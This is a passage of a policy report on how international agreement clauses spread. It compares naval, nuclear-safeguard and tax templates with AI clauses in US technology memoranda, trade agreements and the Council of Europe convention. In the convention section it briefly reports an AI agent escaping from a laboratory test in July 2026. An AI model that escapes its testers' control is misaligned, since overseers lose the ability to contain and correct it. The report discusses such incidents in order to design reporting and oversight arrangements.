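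Other navies had the same problem but were slow to copy the solution. A Soviet destroyer collided with the British carrier *Ark Royal* in November 1970, yet Britain did not sign its own agreement until 1986. West Germany followed in 1988 and France, Canada and Italy in 1989. A frightening accident had helped to produce the original agreement, but the copies also needed the improvement in relations with Moscow during those years. No great power had to force the wording on anyone. The Soviet Union or Russia was a party to nearly all of the agreements, which fits the finding by Peacock and colleagues that wording spreads between agreements through a shared member.

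The British negotiators adapted the wording. The 1972 agreement covers incidents "on and over the high seas", while the British one covers incidents "beyond the territorial sea", which better fits the law of the sea as governments rewrote it in 1982. Neither agreement covers incidents closer to shore. In February 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, inside waters the Soviet Union claimed. The countries that signed later kept the same limit. The limit was probably necessary for agreement, since no coastal state wants foreign navies to have a say in its own waters, but it excluded the place where a confrontation was quite likely.

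China and the US never signed an equivalent. Their 1998 maritime agreement has no rules on how ships should behave. Chinese officials disliked a model that they associated with Cold War enemies, and some American naval lawyers opposed giving China's navy the status that the Soviet navy had enjoyed. In 2014 both countries and the other members of a Pacific naval forum accepted a non-binding code for unplanned encounters at sea. A template's history can therefore make it harder to reuse. Chinese officials may be less willing to accept an AI incident clause if its supporters present it as based on the Soviet agreement than if they present the same content without that link.

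### Nuclear safeguards

After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly in buildings near those the IAEA had been visiting. The agency's existing agreements focused on material that governments declared. In May 1997 its Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, which requires states to report much more, including some research without nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. Inspectors can ask for access to further locations, usually with 24 hours' notice. The host state may limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as they can still do their job. The Board can revise the lists of reportable activities and equipment on expert advice, and changes take effect after four months.

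The Board told its staff to use the model as the standard text. States that had accepted full safeguards could refuse the protocol, but if they accepted it, they had to take all of the model's measures. This kept the copies consistent and saved small countries from drafting their own. Adoption could still be slow. Australia signed within about four months, but most EU members were not bound until April 2004.

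Much of the later growth came with some form of pressure. Iran signed in 2003 after its secret facilities were exposed, and Libya signed in 2004 after giving up its weapons programme. The United Arab Emirates accepted the protocol as part of a 2009 agreement that gave it access to American nuclear technology. In 2011 the main nuclear exporters made the protocol a normal condition for selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, although they allowed for the regional inspection system that Brazil and Argentina run together.

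The countries that refuse do so partly because they see the obligations as unequal. Brazil has long argued that states without nuclear weapons should not accept more duties while the nuclear powers keep their arsenals, though it also wants to protect its enrichment technology. Egypt objects that Israel remains outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government without a frontier AI developer could make a similar complaint if it had to register its few data centres while the US and China refused inspections.

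The nuclear powers adopted the same model protocol on easier terms. The American version, signed in 1998 but not in force until 2009, reproduces the model protocol's measures but adds an exclusion for activities of direct national security significance. The exclusion is short, so a text-comparison program would find the American protocol very similar to Australia's, but in practice the exclusion lets Washington decide which sites inspectors may not enter. India's protocol has the same name but contains only a small part of the model protocol.

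States that signed the same wording have also behaved very differently. South Korea's protocol entered into force in February 2004, and that August the government disclosed that its scientists had secretly enriched a small amount of uranium in 2000. Iran applied its protocol voluntarily until 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. South Korea's case is some evidence that a broad duty to declare can reveal facts that a narrower one would not. Iran's case shows that a signature provides little assurance if a government never ratifies the text and can stop applying it when relations deteriorate.

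### Tax information

In 2002 a group convened by the OECD published a model agreement on exchanging tax information. The group included offshore financial centres such as Bermuda, the Cayman Islands and the Isle of Man as well as rich countries. Under the model, one government can ask another for information that is "foreseeably relevant" to a tax case. The other government must obtain the information from banks and companies, even if it doesn't need it for its own purposes. If it can't deliver within 90 days, it must explain why. The requesting government must keep what it receives confidential. An AI clause that required a state to obtain test results or chip records from its companies would need almost the same provisions.

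Tax havens earned money from secrecy, so a good draft and a part in the negotiations gave them little reason to sign. The US had also weakened the campaign in 2001 by withdrawing support for parts of it. After the financial crisis, governments that had just rescued their banks needed revenue, and at the London summit in April 2009 the G20 threatened sanctions against uncooperative jurisdictions. The OECD published a list on the same day, and a jurisdiction could leave its middle category by signing twelve agreements that met the standard. Switzerland, Luxembourg, Austria and Belgium had resisted sharing bank information for years but had agreed to do so in March, as the summit approached.

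The target of twelve signed agreements rewarded the ones that were easiest to get. The Nordic countries and territories negotiated as a group, so a tax haven could gain seven agreements from one set of talks. Some tax havens signed with each other. Monaco, for example, signed with San Marino, although neither was likely to have many questions about the other's taxpayers. Governments should expect the same if they measure progress on AI by the number of clauses in force. They should instead ask whether the agreements connect the countries that have developers with the countries that are exposed to their models.

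The template also became outdated quickly. It provides for information exchange only on request, and an official has to suspect a taxpayer before asking. From 2017, many governments sent each other bank data automatically under a newer standard, which more than 100 jurisdictions have since joined. The US has not joined, although a 2010 US law makes foreign banks report on American customers. The US was powerful enough to obtain the information on its own terms, so it had less need of a shared text.

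Researchers have rarely measured what copied clauses achieve, but the economists Niels Johannesen and Gabriel Zucman did so for the tax agreements by comparing bank deposits in tax havens before and after the 2009 wave. When a haven signed an agreement with a country, deposits there by that country's residents fell by about 11%. Most of the money was not returned to the owners' countries, and seems instead to have moved to havens that had no agreement with those countries. The clauses changed behaviour but did not stop much tax evasion. AI developers could similarly move their training to a country that had signed no agreement if it were just as cheap there, though data centres are harder to move than bank deposits.

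## How far AI clauses have spread so far

Governments have begun to copy AI clauses from each other, though the copied clauses require little. In the clearest case, the US signed a "technology prosperity deal" with the UK in September 2025, then with Japan and South Korea in October. These memoranda cover many technologies, and each includes cooperation between the two countries' AI institutes.

### One clause and its copies

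The table compares the institute clause in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with the UK to the one in the Japanese Cabinet Office's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal*.

| | United Kingdom | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | "advancing the partnership" | "Advancing and refocusing the partnership" |
| Shared mission | "to promote secure AI innovation" | "to promote AI innovation by fostering a secure and trustworthy AI ecosystem" |
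| Measurement | "best practices in metrology and standards development for AI models" | "best practices in metrology for AI and industry standards development" |
| What to understand better | "the most advanced model capabilities" | "both advanced AI models and sector-specific applications" |
| Stated purpose of that understanding | None | "to drive continued AI adoption" |
| Staff | "exchanging talent between the Institutes" | None |

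Metrology is the science of measurement. For AI, it includes checking whether a test measures what it is meant to and would give the same result if repeated.

If shared runs of at least five words count as copying, 22 of the Japanese clause's 65 words (about 34%) match the British clause. Eight of those 22 are "the" and the name of the American institute. The median trade agreement in Allee and Elsig's study took 69% of its text from its closest match, although a single clause and a whole treaty aren't strictly comparable. The 34% figure understates the resemblance, because the Japanese clause covers the same points in the same order.

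The Japanese clause focuses less on dangerous abilities and more on everyday use than the British one. A tester who wants to know whether a model can help build a weapon needs to understand "the most advanced model capabilities", but not how well banks are adopting chatbots. Japan's clause also lacks the staff exchange, which may be the British clause's most practical promise because a visiting tester can learn methods that never appear in a report.

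The texts don't show which government asked for most of these changes, but "refocusing" probably came from Washington. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) claimed that the British deal "strengthens and refocuses" the institutes' partnership, although the clause itself uses only "advancing". "Refocusing" appeared in the Japanese clause a month later. The US had renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, so the administration presumably wanted its partners to put less weight on safety as well.

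South Korea's memorandum follows the same pattern. The White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* describes a partnership refocused on "metrology and standards innovation", and Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* lists safety standards among the plans. The memorandum's opening sentence on AI, quoted in Hoodline (2025), is closer to the Japanese text than to the British. Both Asian memoranda include plans for "advancing shared work on industry standards" and then cover children's digital wellbeing, which is not in the British one.

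Neither the British nor the Japanese clause obliges a government to open a model to the other's testers or to report an incident. "Improving understanding" could include joint tests, but the company that owns the model would still have to agree. Nothing else in the two memoranda creates these obligations. In both, the governments promise to cooperate on research security, which means protecting universities and laboratories. The British text mentions computing power, but as something for researchers to share, and has no provision for declaring it.

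The two memoranda also create no legal obligations and commit no money. Cole Donovan of the Federation of American Scientists, a former US science official, said in McKenzie's *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* (2025) that such cooperation could take years to produce tangible results. The weak form was a choice, since the US and Japan have had a legally binding science agreement since 1988 and have now extended it indefinitely, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *United States*. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy and signed both Asian deals, said in Japan that "we reject global governance of AI innovation" and that the US wanted bilateral agreements like this one.

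### How a trade dispute stopped the British deal

The British memorandum "becomes operative alongside substantive progress" on a separate trade deal that the two governments agreed in May 2025 (Section III). The Japanese memorandum has no such condition and took effect when both sides had signed.

In December 2025 the US suspended the British deal. Kratsios wrote that Britain had to make "substantial progress" in the trade talks before work could resume, according to TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal*. China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) quotes an American statement that explicitly relied on Section III. The complaints behind the suspension were about digital regulation, food standards and rules on industrial goods, not the AI institutes.

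Either government can end the memorandum with 180 days' written notice, unless they agree on another date. Section III let Washington stop work without that notice, and Britain had no legal remedy because the memorandum is not binding. Drafters of an incident clause should therefore keep it free of conditions like those in Section III, or add a sentence under which incident notices continue while the parties suspend other cooperation.

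Work on the UK-US tech deal resumed only in part. In February 2026, CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports* relayed a *Financial Times* report of new talks on nuclear power and fusion, though Reuters could not immediately verify the report. RIA Novosti's *СМИ* (2026) cited the same report as saying that the AI and quantum parts were not progressing. By September the two countries were ready to sign separate fusion agreements, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *UK and US fusion strike partnership to accelerate clean energy* (2026). In late October, Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026) still described the revival as partial, with Britain's 2% tax on large digital companies and its online safety rules unresolved.

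South Korea's memorandum with the US has gone more smoothly. In February 2026 the two countries agreed to set up a working group to carry it out, with AI among its subjects, according to MLex's *South Korea, US form working group to implement AI, tech deal* (2026). A non-binding text can therefore lead to organised work, at least while the two governments are on good terms.

### Later American deals

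The US signed a similar memorandum with Sweden on 22 May 2026 and another with Finland on 29 October. The British and Japanese preambles open with the same 28 words about ushering in "the next Golden Age of Innovation". The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2026) with Sweden keeps most of those words but changes the phrase to "a new age of innovation". The second paragraph of its preamble comes almost entirely from the Japanese text, so American officials seem to have started from a recent version rather than the British original.

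The agreements have moved towards exports and communications networks. *US, Sweden Ink Technology Prosperity Deal to Boost Innovation* (Jamison, 2026) lists AI research, telecommunications and subsea cables, and MeriTalk's *US, Finland Sign Technology, Critical Minerals Agreements* describes joint support for selling AI hardware, models and software abroad. Neither account mentions a partnership between AI institutes. This may only be because neither Sweden nor Finland was a founding member of the institutes' network in its own right.

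The San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 has the same emphasis. The UK, Japan and South Korea signed it, along with Australia, India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Its working groups will cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains and security, according to Anews.

In June 2026 Britain's business secretary, Peter Kyle, proposed a technology partnership with the EU modelled on the American deal, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026). By then the American deal had been suspended for months and only partly revived, so negotiators can evidently find a template attractive before anyone knows whether it works.

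### AI in digital trade agreements

Singapore started an older group of AI clauses in June 2020, when it signed the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement with Chile and New Zealand. Under its AI article, the parties "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for the "trusted, safe and responsible use of AI technologies", and to take account of principles such as transparency and fairness. Singapore's agreement with Australia, signed two months later, repeats the phrase about trusted, safe and responsible use. It adds that the parties "shall cooperate" by sharing research and industry practices. This is firmer than "shall endeavour", but they only have to cooperate in line with their own policies.

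Singapore's 2022 agreements with the UK and South Korea contain similar articles, and the UK one also covers other emerging technologies. South Korea also accepted the 2020 partnership's AI article when it joined in 2024. Singapore took part in all these negotiations, which again fits Peacock and colleagues' finding that wording spreads through a shared party.

None of these trade agreement articles requires a party to open a model to evaluators, report an incident or disclose computing power. Trade officials wrote the first of them more than two years before ChatGPT was released, when their main worry was that incompatible national rules would make AI products harder to sell abroad. The articles do give officials from several countries a reason to discuss AI rules, and a trade agreement usually has a committee that could consider stronger wording later.

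Sisto and van der Marel, in *The Trade Effects of AI Provisions in PTAs*, published by the think tank ECIPE, tried to determine whether soft provisions like these have any effect. They searched a database of more than 430 trade agreements concluded between 2000 and 2022 for 22 kinds of provision that matter to AI, and found 537 examples in 137 agreements. About 60% were binding.

The definition of "AI-related" behind the figure of 137 is very broad. It includes bans on customs duties for electronic transmissions, rules on personal data, and provisions on source code. A ban that could stop a regulator from examining an AI system and a promise to cooperate on AI ethics both count as AI provisions. The figure therefore doesn't show how many agreements mention AI by name.

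Sisto and van der Marel then looked at trade in the industries where European companies use AI most, using a gravity model, a standard way of estimating how much two countries will trade. They controlled for yearly changes in each country, lasting features of each pair such as distance, and any steady trend in the pair's trade. The remaining differences should show whether countries with more of these provisions trade more. Binding provisions were associated with about 13% more trade and non-binding ones with about 12%.

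The evidence that soft provisions work almost as well as hard ones is thin. If they do, a government could settle for a weak AI clause without losing much. Both results are significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten if the provisions had no effect. They lost significance in some checks, including one that allowed for delayed effects. The trade data also stop in 2020, and Singapore's partnership with Chile and New Zealand took effect in January 2021, so the study provides almost no evidence about clauses that name AI.

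Trade also differs from safety. A company may export more because it expects two countries' rules to become compatible, even if neither country is legally required to change them. A government gains no similar profit from telling a rival that one of its own AI systems has escaped.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. Unlike the memoranda, the convention will bind its parties once in force. They must make sure AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. This includes assessing risks, giving people harmed by these systems a way to complain, and considering whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

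The convention's duties are firmest for public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each state must address the risks but can choose between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". The convention doesn't cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally excludes research on systems that are not yet available, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, might therefore fall outside the convention until the agent reaches somebody's personal data.

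This explains why Schwab and colleagues found that the convention created no duty specific to general-purpose AI. Its obligations concern the effects of any AI system on people's rights, from a frontier model to a simple program that sorts benefit claims. The convention has no category for the most capable models, no computing threshold and no duties for the companies that develop them. A state could cite its general duty to assess risks as a reason to regulate such companies, but the convention doesn't require it to.

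The closest thing to an incident clause is an article on cooperation. It says the parties "shall, as appropriate, exchange relevant and useful information" about AI's significant effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research or in private companies. This could cover a serious incident, but the article sets no deadline, doesn't name the events that would trigger sharing, and has no confidentiality rule. The words "as appropriate" also let each government decide what to send.

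The convention's signatories include the EU, the UK, the US, Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine. By September 2026, only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not one. Even if four more signatories ratified in December, it would not enter into force until April 2027. A conference of the parties would then meet to discuss how it was working, and each party would have two years from joining to report on what it had done.

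### Institutes and a common form

The AI institutes have gone further in practice than most of these texts require. Their international network began work in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", as the American institute's had.

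The network has no treaty and no power over companies. Its members compare methods and run tests together. After their first pilot on a Meta model, they tested models in ten languages, because safeguards that work in English may fail in other languages. A third exercise, in July 2025, examined whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, assisted fraud or created cybersecurity risks. If institutes get different results from the same test, they can find out whether the cause is the language, the scoring or the model's setup.

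Smaller agreements are forming alongside the network. The Canadian and South Korean institutes have signed their own memorandum on AI safety, according to Law360 Canada's *Canada, South Korea sign AI safety and innovation agreement*. In June 2026, standards bodies from South Korea, Singapore, the UK, Australia and Canada agreed to work on concepts, testing methods and conformity assessment before formal international standards exist. The Korea Times (2026) reports that they plan workshops, technical reports and pilot projects. The US is not part of that agreement, so this work could continue if the US government lost interest.

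The most reusable text on incidents may be the OECD's common framework for reporting AI incidents, a 29-item form published in February 2025. The items include what happened, how severe the harm was, who suffered it and what kind of AI system was involved. Only a few are compulsory, so a reporter who knows little on the first day can still submit a report. The OECD's definition of an incident resembles the EU's, since both cover harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property and the environment. The OECD also has a separate category for hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm.

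The OECD form is voluntary, but a drafter could attach it directly to a treaty as Annex B of the specimen incident clause. Governments that already collected reports in this format could then share them without rewriting. The OECD designed the form for learning from incidents and comparing them across countries, so the drafter would have to add a contact point and sharing labels for urgent notices between rivals.

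### Whether weak clauses lead to stronger ones

The record so far can be read hopefully, as a first stage in which officials get used to each other and agree on terms. When governments want a real duty, they can add it to a text they already know. A gloomier reading is that the weak text becomes the normal one, which negotiators copy because everybody has accepted it before. A government that wants to avoid a duty can then point to the cooperation it already has.

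The dealings between the American and British institutes give some support to each reading. In April 2024 their governments signed a memorandum and announced at least one joint test of a publicly available model. By the end of that year the institutes had gone beyond this and jointly tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. On the hopeful reading, the 2025 clause should have been stronger, but it does not mention joint tests. It leaves existing agreements untouched, so the earlier promise may survive, but the newer text is vaguer, and it is the one other countries have copied.

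This does not prove that the weak wording did any harm, because the US had changed presidents in between and the new administration would probably have wanted a vaguer clause whatever the old one contained. Singapore's agreements don't prove harm either. Their AI articles did not become much firmer between 2020 and 2022, but there is no sign that anyone proposed a stronger version and had it rejected. Kratsios came closest to using weak agreements as a substitute when he contrasted them with global governance, but he opposed global governance anyway.

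The Council of Europe's 1981 convention on personal data suggests that a treaty can be strengthened later, but that this can be extremely slow. The original convention had no duty to report data breaches. Governments agreed on an updated version with such a duty in 2018, 37 years later, and in 2025 the update still lacked the ratifications it needed to enter into force.

Several texts could show which reading is right.

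| Text to watch | Sign that weak wording helps | Sign that it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A revived AI section in the US-UK deal | It builds on the 2025 clause and adds joint tests of unreleased models | One side asks for tests and the other answers that the 2025 clause is enough |
| Plans of the US-Korean working group | They set dates for tests or adopt a form for incidents | They rule out such work because the memorandum does not mention it |
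| Singapore's next digital agreement | "Shall endeavour" becomes a duty to share particular test results | A party rejects that duty because earlier agreements lack it |
| First decisions under the Council of Europe's convention | The parties adopt a common incident form or start work on a protocol | They refuse because the existing article already covers information sharing |

Repetition of a weak clause would not by itself show that the old wording blocked a stronger one, since governments may simply not want a stronger one. To show that it did, researchers would need drafts, minutes or interviews showing that a negotiator proposed a duty and others objected by citing the existing text. Governments seldom publish drafts or minutes during talks.

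Some pairs of countries already have a weak AI clause, while others with similar institutes and equally good relations have none. Comparing them would also help show whether weak clauses lead to binding ones. If the pairs with a clause agreed to binding notice or testing sooner, the clauses probably helped, and if they agreed later, the clauses may have delayed agreement. No difference would suggest that the wording mattered less than whether the governments wanted an agreement. Drafters could then take whatever first step was on offer without worrying about setting a bad precedent.
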